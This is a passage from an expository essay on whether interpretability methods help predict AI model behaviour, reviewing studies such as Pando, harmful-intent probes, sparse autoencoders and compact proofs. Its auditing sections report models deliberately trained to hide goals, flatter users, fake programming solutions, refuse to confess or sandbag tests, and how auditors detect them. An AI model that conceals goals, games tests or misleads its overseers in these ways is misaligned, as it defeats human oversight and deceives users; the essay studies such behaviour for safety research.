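The failures show what the simulation was missing. A type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not simulated ones. Shiu and colleagues suspect that it silences a second neuron that normally holds the movement back. Neurons in the simulation are inactive until something excites them, so there was no activity to silence. Another type, Usnea, seems to rely on a kind of chemical signal that the simulation leaves out.

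These predictions are about the effects of interventions, and nobody could use them to forecast when a free fly will next eat. They also depended on earlier research that had identified the taste neurons and the motor neuron, so the team knew where to put signals in and read them out.

Other researchers have filled the gaps in a wiring diagram by assuming what a circuit is for. Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the same wiring as part of the fly's visual system. They didn't know how the individual neurons behave, so they trained the unknown settings until the network could detect motion. Its neurons then behaved much like the real ones in 26 earlier studies. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed that two artificial networks with identical wiring can behave very differently if their neurons have different properties. Recordings from a few neurons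 were often enough to predict what the rest would do.

Researchers can predict very little from a wiring diagram until they also know how the parts respond to their inputs and where signals enter and leave. If they can't measure how the parts respond, they may be able to infer it from a few recordings or from the task the circuit performs. Jonas and Kording knew all of this about their chip, so they could predict its behaviour perfectly by running the simulation. To predict it without running the simulation, they would also have needed to know what groups of transistors do together, such as adding two numbers. Similarly, AI researchers can run a model on any input they think of, but to predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has thought of, they need to know what groups of its parts do together.

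## Does interpretability help predict what a model will do?

A main reason people give for studying the internals of AI models is to predict what they will do with new inputs, but direct tests of whether this works are recent. In most of these tests, access to a model's internals added little to what its inputs and outputs already revealed.

### What researchers hoped to predict

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues described the field's goals as of January 2025 in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They defined understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. By this standard, an explanation that doesn't help anyone predict the network's behaviour or achieve another practical goal isn't understanding. In late 2026, Barez and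 colleagues still listed prediction as one of the field's aims, alongside evaluating and controlling behaviour.

Researchers hope interpretability will help them predict behaviour in new situations. For example, someone may have trained a model to misbehave whenever it sees a secret phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the phrase, but researchers who found the mechanism could predict what would set it off. More ambitiously, they might list everything inside a model, find nothing related to bioweapons, and predict that it can't tell anyone how to make them. This requires a complete list, which nobody has for a large model. Researchers have proved bounds on a network's accuracy, but only for a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, and with great difficulty.

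The other hope is to predict which capabilities will appear during training. For example, some transformers develop "induction heads", parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A model tends to get better at using information from earlier in the text around the time these heads appear, so someone who saw them forming might anticipate the improvement. But many capabilities take a long series of steps, and interpretability researchers have mostly studied how a model chooses a single token.

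It seems possible to predict some of a model's behaviour in new situations without understanding its internals, although Sharkey and colleagues call this "arguably impossible". Lee and colleagues describe models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers experimented with the inputs and found that these models could often give the right answer after reading only one of the two sentences, so they must have been using shortcuts. This was a good reason to expect the models to fail on sentences where the shortcuts don't work, and they did. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability could reveal such shortcuts without anyone having to guess which inputs to try.

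Sharkey and colleagues also accept that interpretability methods have not yet outperformed black-box baselines, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers have to beat such a baseline to show that interpretability helps with prediction.

### 720 models with hidden rules

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, made this comparison on models whose decision rules they had chosen. They trained 720 copies of a small version of Google's open model Gemma 2, with about 2 billion weights, to make yes-or-no decisions. Each copy decided whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violated a safety policy. Each decision came with ten facts, such as the car's brand and price, and each copy learned its own hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. One rule might be to answer "yes" only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is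 above 70.

If researchers can learn a model's rule by asking it, a tool that recovers the same rule adds nothing. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the copies to explain their decisions truthfully and a third to explain them with a false rule based on entirely different facts. They did not train the rest to explain their decisions.

They then gave an AI agent ten of a copy's decisions, chosen at random, and asked it to work out the rule. A second AI model applied this rule to 90 new cases. In some versions of the test, the agent also received the model's own explanations or the output of one interpretability tool, always for the same ten cases. The table gives the percentage of new decisions that the agent's rule predicted correctly:

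| What the agent received besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a refinement of gradients | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

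Each number is an average over 240 models, with a margin of error of about 2 points. When the models' explanations of themselves were truthful, asking for them was the best method. The two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points when the explanations were untruthful. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, the methods behind the bridge feature and the Dallas circuit, gave no reliable benefit in any of the three groups.

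A gradient shows how much the output would change if someone slightly altered part of the input. For each token $t$ in the description of a car, Zhong and colleagues calculated

$$s_t = \left\| \frac{\partial\,(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_t} \right\|$$

where $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, and $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the scores the network gives to the two answers. If $s_t$ is large for "BMW", the brand probably matters to the decision.

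The other methods mostly showed what the text was about. A feature may show that the network represents the car as a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. In 80 of the car-buying models, Zhong and colleagues tested whether each method's scores could separate the facts in the hidden rule from the other facts. The gradient methods did this fairly well, while scores from sparse autoencoders did no better than chance.

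### Knowing what matters isn't enough

The gradient methods helped the agent identify the relevant facts much more than they helped it predict decisions. Zhong and colleagues measured identification with F1, a score that is high only if the agent names most of the facts in the rule and few others. In the models without training in explanation, RelP raised F1 from 62% to 78%, but accuracy on new cases only from 75% to 80%. With rules that used four facts, F1 rose from 34% to 57%, and accuracy only from 57% to 61%.

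An agent might learn that the price matters without learning whether the limit is $20,000 or $60,000. A rule that uses four facts branches at 15 points, each of which can have its own limit, and ten examples can't determine them all. By Dellsén's standard, RelP gave the agent a considerably better idea of what the decisions depend on, but it helped much less with forecasting them.

How useful interpretability looks also depends heavily on the baseline. Zhong and colleagues tried a simple program that never looks inside the model. It generates many possible decision rules, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a vote among them. It correctly predicted 77.1% of new decisions in models with no training in explanation and 78.5% in models with misleading explanations, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%. The program had the advantage of searching only for the right kind of rule, which someone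 investigating a real model wouldn't know. Still, an outsider who guessed the form of the rule well could do about as well as an agent with the best internal method.

Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. The best of the 78 versions it tried was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP.

### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any tool used in this way. Let $A$ be the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the examples and the model's explanations, and $A_W$ the best accuracy they could achieve with the tool's output as well. Then

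$$0 \le A_W - A \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}$$

where $I$ is the extra information that the tool's output gives about the model's decision in a new case. The unit of information here is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats.

The proof has three main steps:

1. The best way to guess a yes-or-no answer is to choose the more probable one. So the tool can't improve accuracy by more than the average amount by which it changes that probability.
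2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, if new information changes the probability by $d$, then $d$ is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones.
3. The average of $K$ over everything the tool might show is $I$, and the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of their average. This gives the bound.

If $I$ is 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of the information in a coin toss, the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.0025}$, or 5 percentage points. A gain this large is possible if, for example, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and the tool's output changes the probability of "yes" to 55% half the time and 45% the other half. Accuracy then rises from 50% to 55%, and the output provides almost exactly 0.005 nats.

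But a tool can also provide information without improving accuracy. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, and the tool changes this probability to 95% or 85%, the best guess is "yes" in either case. This makes accuracy a poor way to judge tools for detecting rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of conversations, and a tool can pick out a group of conversations in which the chance of deception is 20%. The most accurate prediction is still "no deception" for every conversation, so the tool doesn't improve accuracy, but it would be very useful to someone deciding which conversations to read. The tool would improve the Brier score, which takes the probabilities into account.

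The bound also implies that a tool can't help when $I$ is zero. This happens if someone can run the model on the new input and see its answer, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. It also happens if the model has truthfully explained its whole rule. However, the bound compares perfect predictors. A real person or AI agent may gain more than $\sqrt{I/2}$, because a tool can also point out something in the examples that they had missed.

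### Probes on unfamiliar data

A linear probe bases its answer on a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data. If a few features represent the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to those features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

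They tested this on a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 by training probes to detect requests with harmful intent. Some requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a harmful-looking text. The final test took requests from different sources and used jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training.

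Even on the unfamiliar requests, an ordinary linear probe scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A probe that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder usually did much worse. Probes that used about 20 features did very well on requests like those in training, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Retraining the autoencoders partly on chat data closed only about half the gap.

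They offer several possible reasons. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, or the autoencoders may have failed to find those concepts. Ordinary probes also did worse on the autoencoders' approximation of the model's activity than on the activity itself, which suggests that the autoencoders discard some relevant information.

These probes detected whether a request was harmful. They did not forecast the model's behaviour. A model may refuse a harmful request or comply with it, and even a perfect detector of harmful requests can't predict which. The ordinary probe also explains very little. It resembles the brain decoders Chirimuuta discusses, which can be accurate even though people learn little from them about how the brain works.

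Features did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their training data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless training examples contained questions. A probe could therefore have learned to treat anything without a question mark as harmful. They fixed this before the final comparison, and the correction probably helped the ordinary probe too.

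*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar results across a wider range of probing tasks. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did best on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns like the question-mark one. The results may be weak partly because the autoencoders miss most of a model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known, much as Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a chip. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features.

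Ordinary probes don't always work on unfamiliar data either. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes a Predictive Understanding Benchmark, open to any method that produces probabilities. The hardest of its four levels tests whether a method still works on a different model. In a pilot with Gemma 2 2B and two sets of factual questions, a linear probe had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.501 on unfamiliar data, while predictions based on the model's behaviour scored 0.104.

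The published summary of the pilot calls the probe's Brier score of 0.501 "chance" but doesn't specify which version of the score it uses. If the score adds up the errors for both outcomes, the probe did about as well as always saying 50%, which fits the word "chance" better. If it counts only one outcome, the probe did twice as badly as that, and could have done so by being completely certain every time and right only half the time. This would be more worrying in practice, since people would have no warning that the probe was guessing. The predictions based on behaviour were much better under either version.

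Researchers on the same project made a prediction without using any model internals. People under mental strain find it harder to combine several steps of reasoning but can still recognise familiar patterns. The researchers predicted that AI models would show the same difference if they had less room to write out their reasoning, and found this in four families of models. The prediction is about a general tendency, so we can't use it to work out how a model will answer a particular question.

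### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Researchers can also test an explanation by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, do this for models that work with tables of data, such as a bank's records of loan applicants. Many explanations of these models can be written as a curve for each feature, showing how the prediction changes with, for example, the applicant's income. To turn the curves into a predictor, Selbæk and Hammer simply add them up:

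$$g(x) = c_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the applicant's value for feature $j$, $c_j$ is the curve for that feature, and $c_0$ sets the overall level. They score the explanation by the share of the variation in the model's output that $g$ reproduces for applicants who weren't used to make the curves.

They deliberately don't let another AI model learn from the curves, because a powerful learner might find patterns that the explanation had missed, making the explanation look better than it is. The Pando tests are open to a milder version of this problem, because their results depend partly on how well GPT-5.1 can use each tool's output.

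The method also can't fully capture a rule that combines features, because it adds up their separate effects. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant has a job and no debts. Half of applicants have a job, half have no debts, and the two are independent. The model then approves 25% of applicants overall, 50% of those with a job and none of those without. Having a job therefore adds 25 points to the average and not having one subtracts 25, and the same is true of having no debts. For someone who meets both conditions, the explanation predicts a $25 + 25 + 25 = 75\%$ chance of approval, but the model always approves them. It predicts 25% for someone who meets only one condition, although the model always rejects them. The explanation gives the exact average effect of each feature but reproduces only two-thirds of the variation in the model's decisions.

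Selbæk and Hammer tested four explanation methods on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. The best method depended on whether the features were related to one another, as age and income usually are. They also damaged some explanations to test existing measures of quality. Some widely used measures gave the damaged explanation a better score than the original.

This method doesn't apply directly to a language model's circuits, because a circuit isn't a set of curves that can be added up, but the basic question still makes sense. If we scored the Dallas circuit on everything people ask an AI model, it would do extremely badly, even if it is a correct explanation of the Dallas answer. The score would measure both how accurate the explanation is and how much of the model's behaviour it covers.

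### How much do these results show?

Pando, the benchmark pilot and the harmful-intent study all used small models from the Gemma 2 family, released in 2024. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Their internals could be harder to interpret because the models do more, or easier if the models represent concepts more clearly, and the existing results can't show which.

Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results still matter, because a method that fails on simple planted rules is unlikely to succeed on a real model with hidden aims. This is plausible, but planted rules may be harder in one respect. A model may well develop a clear internal representation of deception, which it learns about from a huge amount of text, but it may not develop one for an arbitrary car-buying rule learned in brief extra training. Pando also used existing sparse autoencoders that other researchers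 had made for Gemma 2, so they could not have learned features for the new rules.

The agent might also have been bad at using the tools. Circuit tracing produced so much output that Zhong and colleagues had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens. But poor tool use can't fully explain the results for sparse autoencoders, because their scores picked out the relevant facts no better than chance even when no agent was involved.

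Sparse autoencoders are also a young method. Smith and colleagues reduced their work on them after these results, but they say it is very hard to tell which flaws are fundamental and which are fixable. They point to a newer design that had already made substantial progress on some known flaws.

Other methods have produced more encouraging results. The ordinary probe for harmful intent took little compute and worked almost perfectly on new jailbreaks, so developers could use it to monitor requests. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that used signs inside a model to predict how likely it was to make things up, and other work that predicted which facts it had learned. Both are closer to forecasting behaviour than detecting harmful requests is.

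Researchers have also compared the internal activity of models with up to 32 billion weights before and after extra training. An AI investigator that could see the differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only question the model. This could help testers decide what to look for, though they could know what a model was trained to do without knowing when it will do it.

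So the evidence counts against particular tools, especially sparse autoencoders, much more than against the idea that a model's internals can help predict its behavior. Gradients succeeded in Pando, which suggests that methods are more likely to help if they show what a decision depends on, not just what the model has represented.

### Theories that predict averages

Other researchers try to predict how training will go without explaining what any particular part of the network does. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging and call it "learning mechanics". They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They hope to predict overall properties of a network without tracing each circuit, as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

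Scaling laws are one example. As developers make models bigger and train them on more data, the models' average error in predicting text falls in a regular way. Suppose the reducible part of this error falls by 20% each time a model gets ten times bigger. If it is 1 for a small model, it should be 0.8 for a model ten times the size and 0.64 for one a hundred times the size. A developer who has measured the first two can estimate the third before paying to train it. Such laws help developers decide how to divide their computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more data.

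These are forecasts that can turn out to be wrong. Simon and colleagues want the theory to make precise numerical predictions that people can check in simple, repeatable experiments. They also hope it will eventually support AI safety, partly by giving interpretability researchers a firmer foundation. Sharkey and colleagues similarly hope that small mechanisms such as induction heads will help explain large changes during training.

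But the theory mostly concerns averages, and Simon and colleagues prioritize accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst case. Someone deciding whether to release a model often cares more about rare cases. A scaling law could correctly predict the average error of two models without showing that one of them occasionally gives dangerous advice.

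## Evidence that can stand in for a behavioural forecast

Scientists have explained the impact that ended the Cretaceous and the change that let one of Lenski's populations feed on citrate, though nobody forecast either. Instead of forecasts, they had evidence that would have been surprising if their explanations were wrong. Interpretability researchers can look for this kind of evidence when they can't forecast what a model will do.

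### Changing a part of the model

Researchers who think that part of a model produces a certain behaviour can alter that part and see whether the behaviour changes as they expect. The Dallas circuit passed this test when the model's answer changed to Sacramento. Passing shows that the part makes a difference on the prompts they tried.

Interventions can also fix mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe a model that assesses arthritis from knee X-rays by first identifying medical signs that experts have defined. Its assessments improved significantly when experts corrected the signs it had got wrong.

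However, they list three common failures. An intervention may change several behaviours at once. It may work on one prompt and fail on a similar one. Or several features may all seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

Steering for honesty shows how much a broad effect can matter. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to find hidden flaws in other models and let it add a direction for honesty to those models' internal activity. This made the models confess more but did not make them honest, since they often confessed to misbehaviour they had never shown. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and it found the real flaw in 22.3% of its attempts with this tool and 35.5% without it.

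The strength of an intervention can matter too. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two directions that each steer towards their own task but produce a third, unrelated task when added together. Hewitt set out to find such directions, so these results don't show that they are common. Still, someone who tests a direction at one strength can't assume that doubling the strength will produce more of the same effect.

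### Doctor or male?

The third failure is the hardest to notice because every test may have succeeded. In Lee and colleagues' translation example, all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron behind the masculine *el doctor* could represent "doctor" or "male". If researchers switch it off and the model writes *la doctora* instead, they confirm that the neuron affects the choice. But we would expect the same result on either reading, so testing more sentences of the same kind wouldn't show which one is right.

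Sentences about women who are doctors and men who are nurses would help. They would even separate two further possibilities, that the neuron responds to either property or only to both together:

| What the neuron responds to | Male doctor | Female doctor | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" | active | active | inactive |
| "Male" | active | inactive | active |
| Either | active | active | active |
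| Only both together | active | inactive | inactive |

Lee and colleagues see no sign of bias in a neuron that means "male", but the model may still be biased. For example, the sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't mention the doctor's sex. If a "male" neuron is active on it, an earlier part of the model may have inferred the sex from the profession.

So a successful intervention justifies a claim about inputs like the ones tested. To choose between the readings, researchers have to predict what will happen on unfamiliar inputs, which is much closer to a behavioural forecast.

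### Searching for a hidden goal

Researchers who test one part of a model may never learn what they have overlooked elsewhere. One way to measure what they miss is to hide something in a model and ask other people to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this goal. Four teams then searched for the goal without knowing what it was. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of them found it. Four teams are too few to show which tools helped them find it, and no team can repeat the search, because it knows the goal after the first attempt.

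AI agents can play the game repeatedly, since each attempt can start without memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. When researchers pooled the findings of many agents to overcome this, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. However, the researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on a new game.

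The teams didn't know the model's goal, so their answers were novel predictions in Douglas's sense, even though Marks and colleagues already knew the goal. This also kept the teams from fudging an explanation to fit the answer. Pando used planted rules too, but it scored predictions of individual decisions, whereas a team in the hidden-goal game could win without being able to predict when the model would act on its goal.

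### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues used many more models. Each was made from a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each behaviour either through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

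An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and succeeded if any of them was right:

| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6 |
| Getting the model to write the user's messages | 53.2 |
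| Getting the model to continue plain text | 58.0 |

The last three tools use only inputs and outputs. They worked well because a second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts. Without those prompts, the tools were no better than ordinary chat.

Interpretability tools helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others. In one group, the agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 when it could see features related to AI governance from a sparse autoencoder. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests in a model that faked its solutions, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. Jonas and Kording had the same difficulty with their chip, where good data were little use without the right hypothesis.

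Black-box tools don't always perform best. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which access to inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

A blind audit is especially useful because it gives a detection rate, which shows how reassuring it is when an audit finds nothing. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden flaw, and an audit finds 70% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has a flaw falls to

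$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. If the audit finds only 22% of flaws, the chance falls only to about 8%. Both detection rates are realistic for planted flaws. An Anthropic agent that searches broadly for bad behaviour found 7 of 10, and the average success rate across tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest group of models was 22.2%.

However, an agent that makes ten guesses will usually be wrong about most of them, and someone auditing a real model wouldn't know which one to believe. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find, because brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, while a flaw that develops over the whole of training could be more spread out. The detection rate for planted flaws therefore applies to natural ones only to the extent that the two are similar, which nobody has measured.

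### Would the method explain an untrained network?

Before training, a network's weights are random, so it has learned nothing. A method that gives equally convincing explanations of untrained and trained networks is a poor guide to what training has produced.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture that matter to an image model. When they replaced the model's weights with random ones, the highlighting from some popular methods hardly changed. Those methods were mostly tracing the edges of objects, which anyone can find without a trained network.

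In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. The features scored about as well on an automatic test of interpretability as those from trained models. Even a random network responds consistently to the word "Dallas", so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. But this feature reflects the text rather than anything the model learned.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder, such as the directions of its features. The random versions scored up to 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. When researchers used the autoencoders to edit the model's internal activity, the random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

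Suppose researchers can find convincing labels for 80 of every 100 features in a trained network, and for 75 of every 100 in a random one. A convincing label is then only weak evidence that the model learned the feature, because features in the random network are almost as likely to have one. Without that comparison, the 80% would have looked like strong evidence.

A control measures how often a method gives impressive results when there is nothing to find. It doesn't test any prediction about what the model will do. An explanation can pass and still be wrong. The neuron in the translation example would pass because it got its role from training, but we still wouldn't know whether it meant "doctor" or "male". Failing also doesn't refute an explanation that has other support. For example, the best evidence for the Dallas circuit is the answer "Sacramento", which a random network wouldn't give.

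### When two methods agree

Agreement between methods is good evidence if the methods tend to go wrong for different reasons. Suppose two methods each have a 20% chance of wrongly picking out a particular feature. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly pick it out only 4% of the time.

Now suppose that both methods also depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that both pick the wrong feature if it is. The chance that they agree on the wrong feature is then

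$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.04 = 0.136$$

or about 14%. Adding a third method with the same assumption only reduces this to about 11%, and no number of such methods can get it below 10%.

Agreement between methods also has to rule out a rival explanation, as Cleland's smoking guns do. If two methods both find the translation neuron active on male doctors, their agreement doesn't help to decide what that activity means.

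Many interpretability tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. Linear probes look for such a direction, steering adds one, and sparse autoencoders build a dictionary of them. If the same direction can mean different things at different strengths, as in Hewitt's experiment, all three could mislead at once. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can also learn different features, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

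### Were single neurons readable all along?

Superposition, another widely shared assumption, has recently been challenged. Many researchers gave up on studying single neurons because they believed that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. On that view, researchers have to separate the concepts first, usually by training something like a sparse autoencoder. But autoencoders would produce large dictionaries of features whether or not neurons mixed concepts, so their results were never independent evidence of superposition.

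In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later parts to recover. Cammarata now says no later part recovers it, and this was the only such circuit he saw.

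He blames much of the confusion on faults in InceptionV1's design, made worse by weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data. He also examined the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job. Many apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

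A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models, the tools and the standard have all changed since then, so we can't treat the difference between 1.7% and 90% as a single discovery. Cammarata himself says the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing".

A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron, for example, promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel,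 which would look like two unrelated subjects to anyone who examined only what activates the neuron.

These results are fairly independent because they come from different organisations and partly different measurements, and Shone and Dunlap's interventions could have contradicted Cammarata's view. But both results depend on judgements about which concepts are related, and lenient judges would make neurons look more coherent in both. Shone and Dunlap also treat a neuron's output as a direction with a stable meaning. They found that the meaning stays roughly the same across most layers, but this doesn't show that it stays the same at every strength.

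The results count against the claim that neurons combine concepts arbitrarily, but they don't exclude every form of superposition. Linsefors (2026) expects similar compression in the running total that passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*).

A model can also be hard to read even when its individual neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that one model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when just the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons were kept in the selected parts of each layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest did (21.5% compared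 with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons. A complete explanation of one token could therefore be much longer for a larger model, even if every neuron had a clear label.

Other researchers are unconvinced that much has changed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

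The neurons have at least been useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that the neurons steer models about as well as trained methods and help an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Studying behaviour provides a more independent check on any of these tools. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile alone, and that researchers should combine them with severe tests of behaviour in many contexts. Behavioural tests can also mislead, for instance if a model detects that it is being tested. But that problem doesn't depend on whether concepts are directions, so agreement between a probe and a behavioural test is stronger evidence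 than agreement between a probe and a steering experiment.

### Proving a bound

For very small models, researchers can sometimes replace such evidence with a mathematical proof. Suppose a network has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy, but a good explanation of how the network works can make the proof much shorter.

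Suppose researchers think that the network finds the largest number and copies it. For each possible largest number, they can calculate from the weights how much the smaller numbers could interfere in the worst case. If the largest number still wins, the network must be right on every input with that maximum. If the calculation fails for maxima below 10, the researchers count all $10^4$ of those inputs as errors. They have then proved that the accuracy is at least

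$$1 - \frac{10^4}{64^4} \approx 0.9994$$

or 99.94%. The true accuracy could be 100%.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a general version of this method, known as compact proofs. A program takes the weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$, and calculates a number $V$ such that

$$V(\theta, E) \le \text{the model's true accuracy on a chosen set of inputs}$$

A good explanation gives a high value of $V$ after little computation. A bad explanation may give a low value, but it can't give a false guarantee.

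In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers that pick the largest number, and found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds on accuracy. The method can also reveal what an explanation leaves out. Two earlier teams had given conflicting explanations of how the same model performs a mathematical task. Wilson Wu and colleagues couldn't prove any useful bound from either explanation alone. Using a more complete explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for some, but fewer than half, of the networks they trained.

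Like a behavioural forecast, such a proof covers inputs that nobody has run, but it does so with certainty. It requires exact definitions of the inputs and the right answers, which are easy to give for "the largest number" and very hard to give for "an honest reply". A bound on average accuracy also allows rare failures, and the 0.06% in the example could include the cases that matter most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

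### Simplicity and unification

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, or the one that explains the most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call qualities like simplicity and breadth "explanatory virtues" and regard them as reliable indicators of truth.

They define several of them mathematically, including unification. Suppose two lamps are always both on or both off, and each is on half the time. The chance of finding both on is 25% if they have separate switches and 50% if they share one. The shared switch explains the lamps together better than it explains either one alone. Induction heads may be an example in language models, since a model seems to reuse them in many different tasks.

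Another virtue is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by

$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures how complicated it is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score. This resembles the Akaike criterion, which also charges a theory for each addition. Sparse autoencoders do badly here, because some features have little effect on what the model does, so researchers could change them without making the explanation noticeably worse. Circuits do badly on unification, because researchers usually explain each one separately.

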